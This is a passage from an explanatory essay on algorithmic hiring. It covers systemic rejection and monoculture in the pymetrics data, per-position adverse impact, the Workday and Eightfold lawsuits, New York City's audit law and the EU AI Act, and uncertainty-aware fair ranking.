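where $J_i$ is the set of positions to which person $i$ applied. This is the rate one would expect after replacing each person's verdicts with those of $k$ randomly chosen applicants, one from each position.

The actual rate of systemic rejection, meaning rejection from every position a person applied to, was higher than this baseline for every number of applications. It was 10% among people who applied to four positions and 4% among those who applied to ten.

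They made the same comparison for an experiment by Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), who sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies and recorded which ones led to a callback. The baseline predicted systemic rejection well in that experiment. The table's second column gives a rough benchmark that assumes every pymetrics position rejects 41.8% of its applicants. The last column gives the researchers' own baseline for the experiment.

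| Applications | pymetrics, actual | pymetrics, yardstick | Experiment, actual | Experiment, baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10% | 3.1% | 28.9% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 4% | 0.016% | 3.2% | 6.4% |

Only 522 people made ten applications through pymetrics, so 4% is about 20 people. The four-application figure is more reliable because it covers 35,712 people, of whom about 3,600 were rejected everywhere they applied, compared with about 1,100 under the yardstick. But 84% of the applicants applied only once, and the data do not include their results elsewhere. Someone rejected for every pymetrics position they applied to may have found work at a company that did not use pymetrics.

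### Shared error or real differences

When systemic rejection exceeds the baseline, decisions about the same person are correlated. The correlation could have several causes, and it does not mean the decisions are wrong.

People who find a job stop applying, so those rejected earlier are overrepresented among people who reach a fourth or tenth application. This effect is too small to explain the results. If a fifth of recommendations led to a job and ended the search, the expected rate of systemic rejection would rise from 3.1% to 4.4% among people who reach a fourth application, and would still be only about 0.05% among those who reach a tenth.

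Some people applied to more than one position that used the same model. The 1,746 positions used only 555 models, and a person who applies to two positions with the same model within 330 days normally gets the same score for both. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies with the same model. Repeat applications to the same model within a single company may explain part of the excess, but they did not count these.

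The rest probably comes from different models giving the same person similar scores. A correlation of 0.4 between the scores for any two positions would roughly account for the actual figures. If scores are also normally distributed and every position rejects 41.8% of its applicants, about 11% of people with four applications would be rejected everywhere, and about 3% of people with ten.

Two good tests with unrelated errors would also have a correlation of 0.4 with each other if each had a correlation of 0.63 with merit, because 0.63 × 0.63 is about 0.4. So the data would look much the same if every employer had built its own fair test and some applicants were weaker. They would also look much the same if the games mostly measured how people felt on the day and the models weighted the games in similar ways. Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no measure of the applicants'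 quality or of how well the models picked good employees.

The experiment by Kline and colleagues does not settle the matter, because they designed the invented applicants to be equally appealing, so none had a weakness that would follow them from one employer to the next. Employers would probably reach nearly independent verdicts on such applicants even if they agreed closely about what makes a good one. The result shows that the baseline works for equally strong applicants, but real applicants differ in strength, so employers with no vendor in common would still reject some of the same people for good reasons.

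Results from people who played the games again after 330 days could help to separate the explanations. Merit changes little in a year, so if the same model often gave the same person the opposite result the second time, the games would be measuring something short-lived. Comparing hired applicants' scores with their later performance would also help, but it would leave out everyone the employers didn't hire.

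### Applying more widely

Because the models always give the same score for the same gameplay, pymetrics could also calculate whether they would have recommended people for jobs they hadn't applied for. At the researchers' request, it ran a random sample of 1,000 applicants through its models and got complete results for 939 people and 495 models. None of these people was rejected by every model, and the person with the fewest recommendations got them from 52 models, or 11%.

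Nobody applies to 495 kinds of job, however, and many of those jobs would not suit a given person. The researchers therefore limited each person's options to models that shared at least one applicant with a model that had actually scored that person, which left an average of 145 models per person. They drew models at random from these options and counted the people rejected by every model drawn. The rate of systemic rejection fell below 0.1% after 25 applications, compared with 10 if rejections were independent. The exact number is uncertain because 0.1% of 939 people is about one person, so the result depends on a few of the lowest scorers.

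For those few, 25 applications may not be enough. If the person with 52 recommendations had applied to models chosen at random from all 495, the chance that all of them rejected this person would have been about 33% after ten applications and 6% after 25. Even a recommendation would only have put this person in the pool from which recruiters choose.

Employers can share a vendor without getting such closely related verdicts. *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper on this problem, notes that vendors can customise their models for each client. pymetrics did so and still produced related verdicts, but the models on a platform in Mexico differed sharply from firm to firm. Alidaee, Khanna and Koning (2026), in *Learning about Markets from Models*, studied three large employers there whose applicants all answered the same 42 questions through a WhatsApp chatbot. The platform trained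 a separate model for each firm to predict who would stay longer than 90 days. Given one worker who stayed and one who left, each model ranked the worker who stayed higher at least 85% of the time at its own firm, but did no better than chance at the other two.

An applicant who scores badly at one of these firms may therefore score well at another. Alidaee and colleagues estimated that moving each application to the firm where it scored best would raise the predicted chance of staying by 26.9 percentage points for the fifth of applicants with the highest trait scores, and by 16.4 points for the lowest fifth. These are only predictions, since nobody actually moved the applicants. Part of the gain comes from sending people to a firm where everyone stays longer. A model that works this well at one firm and not at all at another may also have learned something about how the first firm collected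 its data.

### Fixed cut-offs and fixed numbers of jobs

Kathleen Creel, who co-wrote the pymetrics study, and several colleagues have argued that systemic rejection is a moral problem even when the people rejected do not belong to any one social group. Ida loses little when one employer turns her down for a poor reason, because the next will probably judge her differently. But she cannot find work if every employer turns her down for that same reason, and a harm that large needs a better justification.

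Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, reply that sharing an algorithm does not reduce the number of jobs. Suppose two firms hire one person each from three candidates, and nothing is known about how the firms will rank them. If both firms use the same ranking, a given candidate is left without a job in two of the six possible rankings. If they rank separately, the candidate is left out in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of rankings, so the chance is one third either way. When the firms share a ranking, the second firm hires the candidate who came second at the first.

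Peng and Garg (2023), in *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, reach the same conclusion for a large market. In their model, every firm wants the people with the most merit but sees only merit plus noise. Firms either all see the same noisy score for a person, which is monoculture, or each see their own. Each firm makes offers to people who score above a cut-off, and the cut-offs settle at the level that fills all the jobs. If firms score separately, people have many chances to get a high score somewhere, so the cut-off has to be higher than under monoculture. The same number of people find work in both cases, but who finds work differs.

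When many firms score applicants separately, nearly all the jobs go to the people with the most merit. Each person's best score decides whether they get an offer, and over many tries a stronger person's best score almost always beats a weaker person's. When the firms share one score, some strong people are unlucky in that score and get no offers, while people who do get offers get them from every firm and can take their favourite job. Extra applications help only when firms score separately, so separate scoring favours people who can submit more of them.

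The advantage of separate scores holds for noise in which extreme errors are very rare, such as normally distributed noise. *Wisdom and Foolishness of Noisy Matching Markets* (2024), a follow-up by Peng and Garg, studies other kinds of noise. If very large errors are common enough, most offers go to people whom some firm scored far too high by chance, and with many firms, hiring becomes a matter of pure luck, as Hedden and Raghavan report.

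The pymetrics models differed from these markets because their cut-off stayed at 0.5 however many jobs there were. With a fixed cut-off, correlated scores do leave more people without a single recommendation. But a recommendation only lets someone compete for a job, and the employers presumably had as many jobs to fill as they would have had with separate vendors. Systemic rejection at the screening stage means that some people compete for many jobs and others for none, so it changes who gets the jobs more than how many people are out of work.

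This matters most if the same people lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan doubt that this would happen, because any decent algorithm would respond to recent job performance and new qualifications. Their argument does not fit pymetrics well, since its models scored only how people played its games. A new certificate would not have changed Ida's score, and she could not play again for 330 days.

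### What employers lose

Sharing a score can also hurt the employers that adopt it. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each hire one person, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared algorithm.

Suppose three candidates would be worth 10, 5 and 0 to either firm. When a firm ranks them itself, each pair in the wrong order halves the likelihood of a ranking. When the algorithm ranks them, each such pair multiplies the likelihood by 0.465. The best candidate then comes first in 57% of a firm's own rankings and 59% of the algorithm's. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires.

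| | Other firm ranks for itself | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 6.21 | 6.15 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 6.36 | 6.17 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, they average 6.17, less than the 6.21 they would average by ranking candidates themselves. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate last, neither firm hires her, whereas if the second firm makes its own ranking, it might still hire her. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when they rank separately.

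The loss is under 1% here, and other work suggests that it is usually limited. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it models. Hedden and Raghavan add that firms can gain by looking for good candidates whom a shared algorithm misses, and that employers who judge separately also make related errors, because people share prejudices and developers train on overlapping data. Crowding may do more harm. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (Baek, 2025) shows that firms with the same scores waste effort when they all pursue the same top candidates, and do much better if some deliberately look further down the list. Firms usually can't tell from their own records which candidates are in demand, so the platform would have to tell them.

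A shared score can also be better than separate ones if it combines more information. In the earlier shortlist example, an applicant with a merit of 2.0 missed the top 5% about 37% of the time because of noise in a single score. If ten employers all used the average of ten such scores with unrelated errors, she would miss it about 2% of the time. Hedden and Raghavan simulated a market with the same amount of noise. Hires were best when firms shared an average of separate scores, almost as good when each firm used its own score, and clearly worse when all firms shared a single unaveraged score. The average is expensive because someone has to develop and run all the separate tests.

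Hedden and Raghavan consider the loss of exploration the strongest objection to monoculture. As with past interviews and clicks, an unlucky start can stop employers from ever learning that someone is good. In their simulations, people repeatedly chose between two options of unknown quality and always took the one with the better record so far. People who all saw the same record failed to identify the better option more often than people split into groups with separate records. A bad start for an option in one group did not stop the other groups from trying it.

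### Adverse impact by position

Bommasani and colleagues also found that, across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, well above the four-fifths threshold. Researchers at pymetrics had earlier reported a similar result.

But US guidelines apply the threshold to each job separately. When the researchers did this, they found adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 of the 772 positions they could test (10.6%) and against Asian applicants in 47 of 883 (5.3%). These positions received 26% of all applications from Black applicants and 15% of those from Asian applicants. (Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* describes these figures as shares of applicants, but those shares were 31% and 19%.) If the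 vendor had recommended both groups for the positions at the rate of the most recommended group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have been recommended.

Averaging across positions can hide such gaps by cancelling them against opposite gaps or by diluting them with positions where the gap is small. Stanford HAI gives an example of cancellation, in which a tool often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Dunham (2026) reports in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the study, said this was roughly what they found. But the study found adverse impact against White applicants in only four positions, which suggests that most large gaps were diluted instead. Suppose nine positions recommend 57% of Black applicants and 58% of White applicants, and a tenth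 recommends 30% and 60%. With equal numbers of applicants in every position, the overall rates are 54.3% and 58.2%, a ratio of 0.93, although the ratio at the tenth position is 0.5.

Testing hundreds of positions will produce some false alarms. Each group is also compared with whichever group did best at that position, and the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. If four groups of 100 applicants each had a true rate of 55%, the highest observed rate would average about 60% and the other three about 53%, a ratio of 0.89 with no real difference between the groups. The researchers therefore counted a position only if its ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false alarms to 5%. That allows for about four false alarms among the 82 positions. Chance also can't easily explain why 82 positions showed adverse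 impact against Black applicants and four against White ones.

The true number may be higher, because about 60% of applicants did not report their race, which left many positions with too few people to test. Nobody knows why the gaps arose. The games include no questions about race, and pymetrics tried to remove such gaps from each model before using it. Adverse impact can occur even when the scores are accurate, and the study cannot show whether the rejected applicants would have done the jobs well, or whether another model would have met the employers' needs with smaller gaps.

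Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately, while the official example for New York City's audit law appears to pool data from different positions and employers. Testing a position separately gives little evidence when it has few applicants. If a position has 30 Black and 30 White applicants, and the model recommends 40% of the Black applicants and 60% of the White applicants, the ratio of the two rates is 0.67, but the gap is not statistically significant. Combining positions that use the same model would give auditors larger samples without averaging different models.

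## The Workday and Eightfold lawsuits

An applicant who suspects that software scored her wrongly usually doesn't know her score and may not know whether the employer used such software. US law gives her no general right to a correct score. Two lawsuits in California may settle what she can demand instead. One accuses Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to handle applications, of discrimination. The other accuses Eightfold AI, which scores applicants for large companies, of breaking the law on consumer reports, which include credit files. No court has decided whether either company did what the plaintiffs allege.

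### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023, claiming that its screening tools put Black, older and disabled applicants at a disadvantage. The federal judge Rita Lin recounts his allegations in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Lin, 2024). He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use the tools, and that none hired him. He says one company rejected him less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m., and another turned him down for a job with much the same requirements as the one he was already doing there as a contractor.

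A long run of rejections is weak evidence of discrimination on its own. If each application has a 3% chance of success, 100 applications will all fail about 5% of the time, and with a 1% chance they will all fail 37% of the time. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's figure of 1.1 billion rejected applications in the period at issue, so many people must have had such runs without any discrimination. Lin let the case continue based on Mobley's run and his allegations about biased training data, because a plaintiff at that stage needs only a plausible claim.

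The dispute now centres on three features. Candidate Skills Match compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The other two, Spotlight and Fetch, came from HiredScore, which Workday bought in 2024. Spotlight measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch suggests past applicants to recruiters. Employers can switch the features on or off. The complaint also alleges that Workday's tools draw on "pymetrics", apparently the games described in the previous section. Workday replied that its software only connects employers to outside products of that kind.

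Workday first argued that it only sells software and employs none of the people who apply. But federal discrimination law also covers an employer's agents. Lin ruled that a vendor can be an agent if employers hand it a traditional hiring function, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. By contrast, she said, if an employer uses a spreadsheet to sort applicants by date of birth and drops everyone over 40, the maker of the spreadsheet program is not responsible, because the program takes no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also considered a vendor that screened out graduates of historically Black colleges without telling its customers. On Workday's reading of the law, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

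The judge dismissed other parts of the case, finding that Workday was not an employment agency because it does not find workers for employers, and that Mobley had not shown that it intended to discriminate. This left the claim of disparate impact, which is that a practice harms a protected group, whether or not anyone meant it to.

In May 2025 Lin let Mobley's lawyers invite others to join the age claim as a collective action. It covers people aged 40 and over who applied through Workday since 24 September 2020 and were "denied employment recommendations". To qualify, an applicant must have been given a result other than a recommendation by Workday's AI, and either the employer must have seen that result or Workday must have rejected the application automatically. A "low" match could qualify, but Lin left the two sides to work out whether a "fair" one would. More than 15,000 people joined.

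### Group patterns and single errors

A plaintiff who claims disparate impact has to identify a specific practice and show that it caused a significant disadvantage for a protected group. The employer has to justify the practice only if the plaintiff shows this. Under Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination, the employer must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. Under the federal age discrimination law, the employer only has to show that the practice rests on a reasonable factor other than age.

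Whether a score measures anything useful therefore comes up only after someone has shown a gap between groups. Suppose 1,000 people over 40 and 1,000 younger people apply for a job, merit is distributed the same way in both groups, and the employer shortlists 100. One tool treats both groups the same but adds as much noise as in the earlier shortlist example. Another measures merit exactly but subtracts 0.2 standard deviations from the score of everyone over 40.

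| | Noisy tool | Tool that marks down older people |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants over 40 on the shortlist | 50 | 40 |
| Younger applicants on the shortlist | 50 | 60 |
| Ratio of selection rates | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| Places given to people outside the true best 100 | 38 | 10 |

The noisy tool makes nearly four times as many mistakes, but only the other tool produces the pattern needed for a legal claim. If Ida lost her place because of noise, she has no claim, because the same thing happened to younger applicants at the same rate. She would also have no claim if the software misread her two-column résumé, unless such layouts were more common in a protected group. Noise can matter legally when it is larger for one group than for another.

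There are reasons for this limit. Congress wrote these statutes to remove barriers to groups that employers had shut out. Every hiring method, including interviews, leads to mistakes, and a law against all such mistakes would let nearly every rejected applicant sue. But employers can buy a tool that works little better than a lottery and never have to defend it, as long as it treats all the protected groups alike.

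Members of the group don't have to show that their own scores were wrong. Lin ruled that disparate impact is a question for the collective, so deciding who belongs doesn't require examining each member's qualifications. The injury is having to compete on unequal terms, not the loss of a particular job. Qualifications could matter later, when the court works out what each person is owed.

Applicants with disabilities can also ask for an adjustment, such as a different test, before the employer decides. This helps only if they know that a test is coming and that their disability will affect the result.

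### Who holds the evidence

To show a group pattern, the plaintiffs need the scores, outcomes and ages of many applicants. Workday stores this information, but under its contracts the employers own it. According to *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler refused on 29 May 2026 to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data. The contracts let Workday release the data under a court order, but Beeler found that Workday does not control the data because it has no right to obtain them on demand. Some employers had answered the plaintiffs' subpoenas by telling the plaintiffs to ask Workday. Beeler encouraged the parties to resolve this between themselves.

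She also let Workday keep its bias tests secret. Its lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice, so attorney-client privilege applied. Workday mentions in a public fact sheet that it tests for bias, but Beeler held that this does not oblige it to produce the tests. An applicant can therefore learn that a vendor has tested its software without learning the results. Workday did have to hand over reports on the make-up of its own workforce, since it uses the same tools for its hiring, but these reports contain little information about applicants at other companies.

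The plaintiffs' lawyers are partly to blame for the gaps. In January 2026, Lin said the evidence suggested they had been "asleep at the wheel", according to Law360's running list of rulings, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. They also seem to have left whole volumes of documents unread for months, according to an order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. They never filed a brief that Beeler had requested in the dispute over customer data and bias tests.

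Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of 10 November 2026. Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the 15,000 people in the collective. It also says the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causes and did not analyse age, because the data contain no ages. Applicants can hardly prove by themselves that they were scored, because a rejection email doesn't show which features an employer had switched on.

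Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on one of the features and from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because most applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so unsuccessful applicants will have similar experiences whether or not the software played a part. A better test would check whether the gap in interview rates between older and younger applicants is wider at employers that use the feature. That test requires the data that Beeler declined to order Workday to produce.

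The other rulings of 2026 mostly went against Workday. In March Lin held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age law, as HR Dive reports. Federal appeals courts in Chicago and Atlanta have held that applicants cannot. In June she let claims under California law proceed because Workday has its headquarters there. In July she refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately, but a higher court could still overturn it after the case ends.

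On 9 March 2027 Lin will hear two motions. The plaintiffs want her to certify nationwide classes for claims of discrimination by race, sex, age and disability. People don't have to sign up to be in a class, so the classes could include millions of applicants. Workday wants her to break up the age collective. Its members would then have to sue individually, and few could afford the statistical analysis that such a case needs.

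Workday argues that a court would have to look at each job separately because its customers configure the features differently and make the decisions themselves. In 2025 Lin ruled that differences between employers did not prevent a joint case at that stage, but she will now apply a stricter test to the evidence. Combining all the employers could also weaken the plaintiffs' case, since combined figures can hide large gaps at individual positions, as they did at pymetrics.

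### Kistler v. Eightfold AI

The case against Eightfold does not require a comparison between groups. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued the company on 20 January 2026, according to FindLaw. They allege that it collects information about applicants from several sources, scores them from 0 to 5 on their likelihood of success, and sends the scores to employers without the applicants' knowledge. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) reports that Eightfold also allegedly labels people with terms such as "team player" or "introvert" before a human reads their applications. Both women applied through web pages with Eightfold's name in the address, and neither got an interview.

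They argue that such a score is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law. The Act defines a consumer report as information that comes from a consumer reporting agency, concerns a person's character, reputation or personal characteristics, among other things, and is used or expected to be used to decide on credit, insurance or employment. A consumer reporting agency is a business that, for a fee, regularly assembles or evaluates information about people to supply such reports to others.

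If the argument succeeds, applicants would gain several rights that discrimination law does not give them:

- The employer would have to tell them about the report beforehand and get their written permission.
- Before rejecting them because of the report, the employer would have to give them a copy and a summary of their rights.
- Eightfold would have to follow reasonable procedures to make its reports as accurate as possible.
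- If an applicant disputed an item, Eightfold would normally have to investigate within 30 days and correct or delete whatever was wrong or impossible to verify.

This would help most with false information. Suppose Eightfold's file gave Ida two years of accounting experience instead of twelve. She would see the error in her copy and could have it corrected before the employer made its final decision. An unlucky score based on correct information is harder to dispute, because a score of 2.5 is a prediction and no document could prove that it should have been 3.5. She could argue that a procedure isn't reasonable if the score changes with the file format, but the Act contains no test of repeatability, so the courts would have to decide whether its duty of accuracy covers such changes.

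The Act also lets an agency withhold credit scores and "any other risk scores or predictors" from people who ask for their file. Applicants would therefore depend mainly on the copy of the report that employers must give them before a rejection, which might not include the score.

Eightfold denies the allegations. According to National Law Review, it says its platform uses data that candidates deliberately shared or its customers provided. In its motion to dismiss, reported by MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026), it argues that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. Software that only analyses an employer's own applications resembles a tool that the employer operates, but if Eightfold adds information from elsewhere, it looks more like an agency compiling a report. An opinion article, TechTarget's *The legal mistake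 courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026), argues that legislators should settle the question because the Act is decades old and courts would be stretching it.

The plaintiffs would have to prove only that Eightfold supplied consumer reports without following the rules, not that the scores were biased or wrong. For wilful violations the Act provides damages of $100 to $1,000 per person, so a class of 100,000 applicants could claim between $10 million and $100 million. Lawyers therefore have a reason to take a case that would be worth very little to one applicant.

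The lawsuit began in a California state court and moved to the same federal district court as the Workday case. Eightfold filed its motion to dismiss in April 2026, and the case was still open on 1 October, when Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, listed it among the current tests of vendors' liability. The choice of court could matter because federal courts require a plaintiff to have suffered a concrete harm, while California's appeal courts disagree on whether people suing under this Act need to show one, according to Fliegel and Simons (2026) in *California Courts of Appeal Split on Standing Requirement*.

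### New York City's audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers hiring software that substantially assists or replaces a human decision. Employers must have an independent auditor examine the software no more than a year before they use it, and must publish a summary of the results. They must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days in advance and name the qualifications and characteristics that the software will assess. Applicants can ask in writing what type of data the software collects and where the data come from, but the law gives them no right to their score.

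The required audit compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity, using the same ratio as the four-fifths rule. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median of everyone tested. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool.

The auditor doesn't have to check whether the scores predict job performance, or whether the same person gets the same score twice. A program that gave every applicant a random score would do very well in the audit, because about half of each group would score above the median.

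The median can also hide a gap at the top of the list. Suppose the second tool in the table above had marked down women instead of people over 40. Among women 46% would score above the median, and among men 54%, a ratio of 0.85. At the actual cut-off the ratio would be 0.66. An employer that interviews only the top 5% could publish the first figure while its shortlists looked like the second. (The law does not cover age, so the auditor would not have to examine the original tool for its effect on older people at all.)

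Penalties run up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026), but enforcement has been weak. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the city agency responsible. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

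### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act sets accuracy requirements for software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates, which it classifies as high-risk. Under Article 15, these systems must reach an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and perform consistently throughout their life. Their makers must state the accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use, and must make the systems as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after its release, its maker must also reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later inputs, which is how past rankings preserve early errors.

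These rules would give a regulator grounds to object to a score that changes with the file format. But Article 15 sets no required level of accuracy, and a developer can satisfy it only by measuring accuracy against some standard. If that standard is agreement with past recruiters, a system could score as accurate and still copy their mistakes. The instructions for use also go to the employer, not to the applicant.

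Article 86 lets an applicant ask the employer for a clear explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must be based largely on the system and significantly affect her, and she must believe it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. Ida could learn that the software had marked her down for lacking a certificate that she holds. She probably wouldn't learn that it would have scored her ten points higher on a differently worded résumé, because the employer would be explaining one decision and would have no reason to run the software again.

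The Act's high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, but in 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for hiring and other uses on the same list. The right to an explanation also depends on the high-risk classification, so applicants probably can't rely on it before then.

EU data protection law already lets people obtain the personal data that a company holds about them and have mistakes corrected. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that calculating a score can count as an automated decision if the company that receives it relies heavily on it. The rules for automated decisions give people the right to contest the result and have a person review it. These rules may not cover an applicant whose recruiter uses the score as only one consideration among several.

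### Disparate impact and the US government

U.S. federal agencies have withdrawn from the kind of case that Mobley brought. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal discrimination law, supported him in court in 2024. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop, as far as they could, enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact. Mills reports that federal officials went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that such enforcement contradicts Title VII itself.

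The order does not change the statute, which Congress amended in 1991 to expressly allow disparate-impact claims, and it does not stop private lawsuits or action by the states. But unlike a private plaintiff, the Commission can demand an employer's records without first getting a case into court. Applicants who suspect a group pattern must now mostly find the evidence themselves, which can take a long time, as the Workday case shows.

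## The KDD 2020 paper recommender

None of these laws requires a ranking to reflect how uncertain its scores are. Singh and colleagues developed a method for producing rankings that do. They tested it with a system that recommended papers to people attending KDD, a yearly data mining research conference, which was held online in 2020. A random half of the users got papers sorted by relevance score. The other half got lists in which a paper sometimes appeared above one with a higher score, most often when the scores were close or unreliable. The theory behind the test is meant for job applicants as well as papers.

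### The rule for two people

Ida, with a score of 0.70, had a 39% chance of being a better accountant than Jonas, with 0.72, yet a list sorted by score always put Jonas first. The axiom of Singh and colleagues rules this out. If one person has at least as much merit as another with probability at least ρ, a fair method should treat that person at least as well with probability at least ρ. Jonas must therefore come first at least 61% of the time and Ida at least 39%. These add up to 100%, so a fair method puts Jonas first in exactly 61% of lists.

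Nobody can prove an axiom, and an employer may reply that fairness only requires choosing whoever is more likely to be better. But the axiom gives sensible answers at both extremes. If the evidence settles that Jonas is better, he always comes first, and if it favours neither candidate, each has an equal chance of coming first. Devic and colleagues explain the axiom in terms of possible futures. If one person turns out better in 60% of them, that person should get the better place 60% of the time.

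The axiom depends on how likely one candidate is to be better than another, not on how much better, which seems wrong when a few candidates might have enormous merit. Suppose one project is certain to have a merit of 1, while another has a 1% chance of a merit of 1,000 and is otherwise worthless. The second has ten times the expected merit, but a fully fair funder can rank it first only 1% of the time. Singh and colleagues answer that a funder who wants breakthroughs should define merit accordingly, for example as the probability of a breakthrough instead of the number of citations.

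That answer creates a loophole. A probability estimated from the evidence is a known number, so if merit is the probability of success, no uncertainty remains and sorting by it satisfies the axiom. An employer could use the same loophole by defining merit as "expected performance, given the file". The axiom constrains rankings only if merit is a fact about the person that the file leaves uncertain, such as how well Ida would do the job.

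### From two people to a whole list

For longer lists the rule has to cover every place. Let $p_{x,j}$ be the chance that a method puts person $x$ in place $j$. The method is φ-fair, where φ (phi) is a number from 0 to 1, if for every person $x$ and every $k$

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_{x,j} \;\ge\; \phi \cdot P(x \text{ is truly among the best } k).$$

The left side is the chance that $x$ appears in the first $k$ places. If Ida has a 60% chance of truly being among the best five, a 1-fair method must put her in the first five places at least 60% of the time, and a 0.5-fair method at least 30% of the time. With φ = 0 there is no restriction, and the employer can just sort the candidates. A regulator or a company could choose a φ between 0 and 1.

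Thompson sampling ranking draws everyone's merits at random from the posterior distribution and sorts people by them, which makes it 1-fair. If the posterior gives Ida a 60% chance of being among the best five, she is among the best five in 60% of the draws, so she gets a top-five place in 60% of the rankings. The same holds for every person and every $k$. The merits have to be drawn jointly because errors can be shared, as with Ida and Jonas's generously graded course.

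Once the posterior is settled, a person's chances are the same under every 1-fair method, so full fairness leaves the employer no choice about them. For a given $k$, the chances on the left side add up to $k$ over all the people, because the list has $k$ places to fill. The probabilities on the right side also add up to $k$, because exactly $k$ people are truly among the best $k$. Because 1-fairness requires every left side to be at least as large as its right side, and the totals are equal, each pair must be equal.

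All the value judgements therefore lie in the choice of posterior, and a biased posterior produces biased lists. Singh and colleagues accept this and think that the judgements belong there. Their example is an admissions officer who believes that rich applicants get higher test scores partly because they can pay for tutors. The officer could subtract points from their scores, but the researchers would rather have the officer state what range of merit a given score suggests for a rich applicant and for a poor one, so that others can challenge the assumption. This works only if outsiders can see and understand the posterior, whereas any applicant can see what a crude deduction of 30 points does.

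### Three applicants and two interviews

Full fairness usually costs the employer something. A small example shows how much, and also how to get most of the fairness for less.

Suppose an employer will interview two of three applicants, Ida, Jonas and Mia. Ida's merit is known to be 1. Jonas and Mia each have a merit of 0 or 1 with even odds, independently of each other. Ties are broken at random. Ida's chance of being the best depends on Jonas's and Mia's merits.

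| Merits of Jonas and Mia | Probability | Ida's chance of being first | Ida's chance of being in the first two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| One is 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both 1 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

Her overall chance of truly being first is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 14/24. The same calculation gives her a 22/24 chance of being in the first two. Jonas and Mia split the remaining probability equally, so each has a 5/24 chance of being first and a 13/24 chance of being in the first two.

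An employer that cares only about merit always interviews Ida and either of the others, for an expected total merit of 1.5. Thompson sampling, which is fully fair, leaves Ida out of the interviews in 2 of 24 lists. This lowers the expected total by 2.8%, to 35/24, or about 1.458.

To lose less merit, the employer could use Thompson sampling with probability φ and a fixed best ranking the rest of the time. This mixture is always φ-fair, but it gives up more merit than necessary. Suppose the fixed ranking is Ida, Jonas, Mia. Mia then gets an interview only when the employer samples, so φ has to be close to 1 before she has a decent chance. At φ = 12/13, or about 0.92, the mixture's expected merit is 1.462, so the employer has already lost most of the merit that full fairness gives up.

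The employer can get the same fairness and keep the expected merit at 1.5 by always interviewing Ida and tossing a coin between Jonas and Mia, who are equally promising. Jonas and Mia then each have a 12/24 chance of an interview, which is 12/13 of the 13/24 that full fairness requires. If Ida comes first in, say, 58% of the lists, the first place is also at least 12/13-fair to everyone. Mixing does worse because it sometimes leaves Ida out, which lowers the expected merit, while its fixed ranking still favours Jonas over Mia, which does not raise it.

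Singh and colleagues find the best method for any φ with a linear program, a standard kind of optimisation in which the goal and the limits are all sums of the unknowns. The unknowns are the chances $p_{x,j}$. The program maximises

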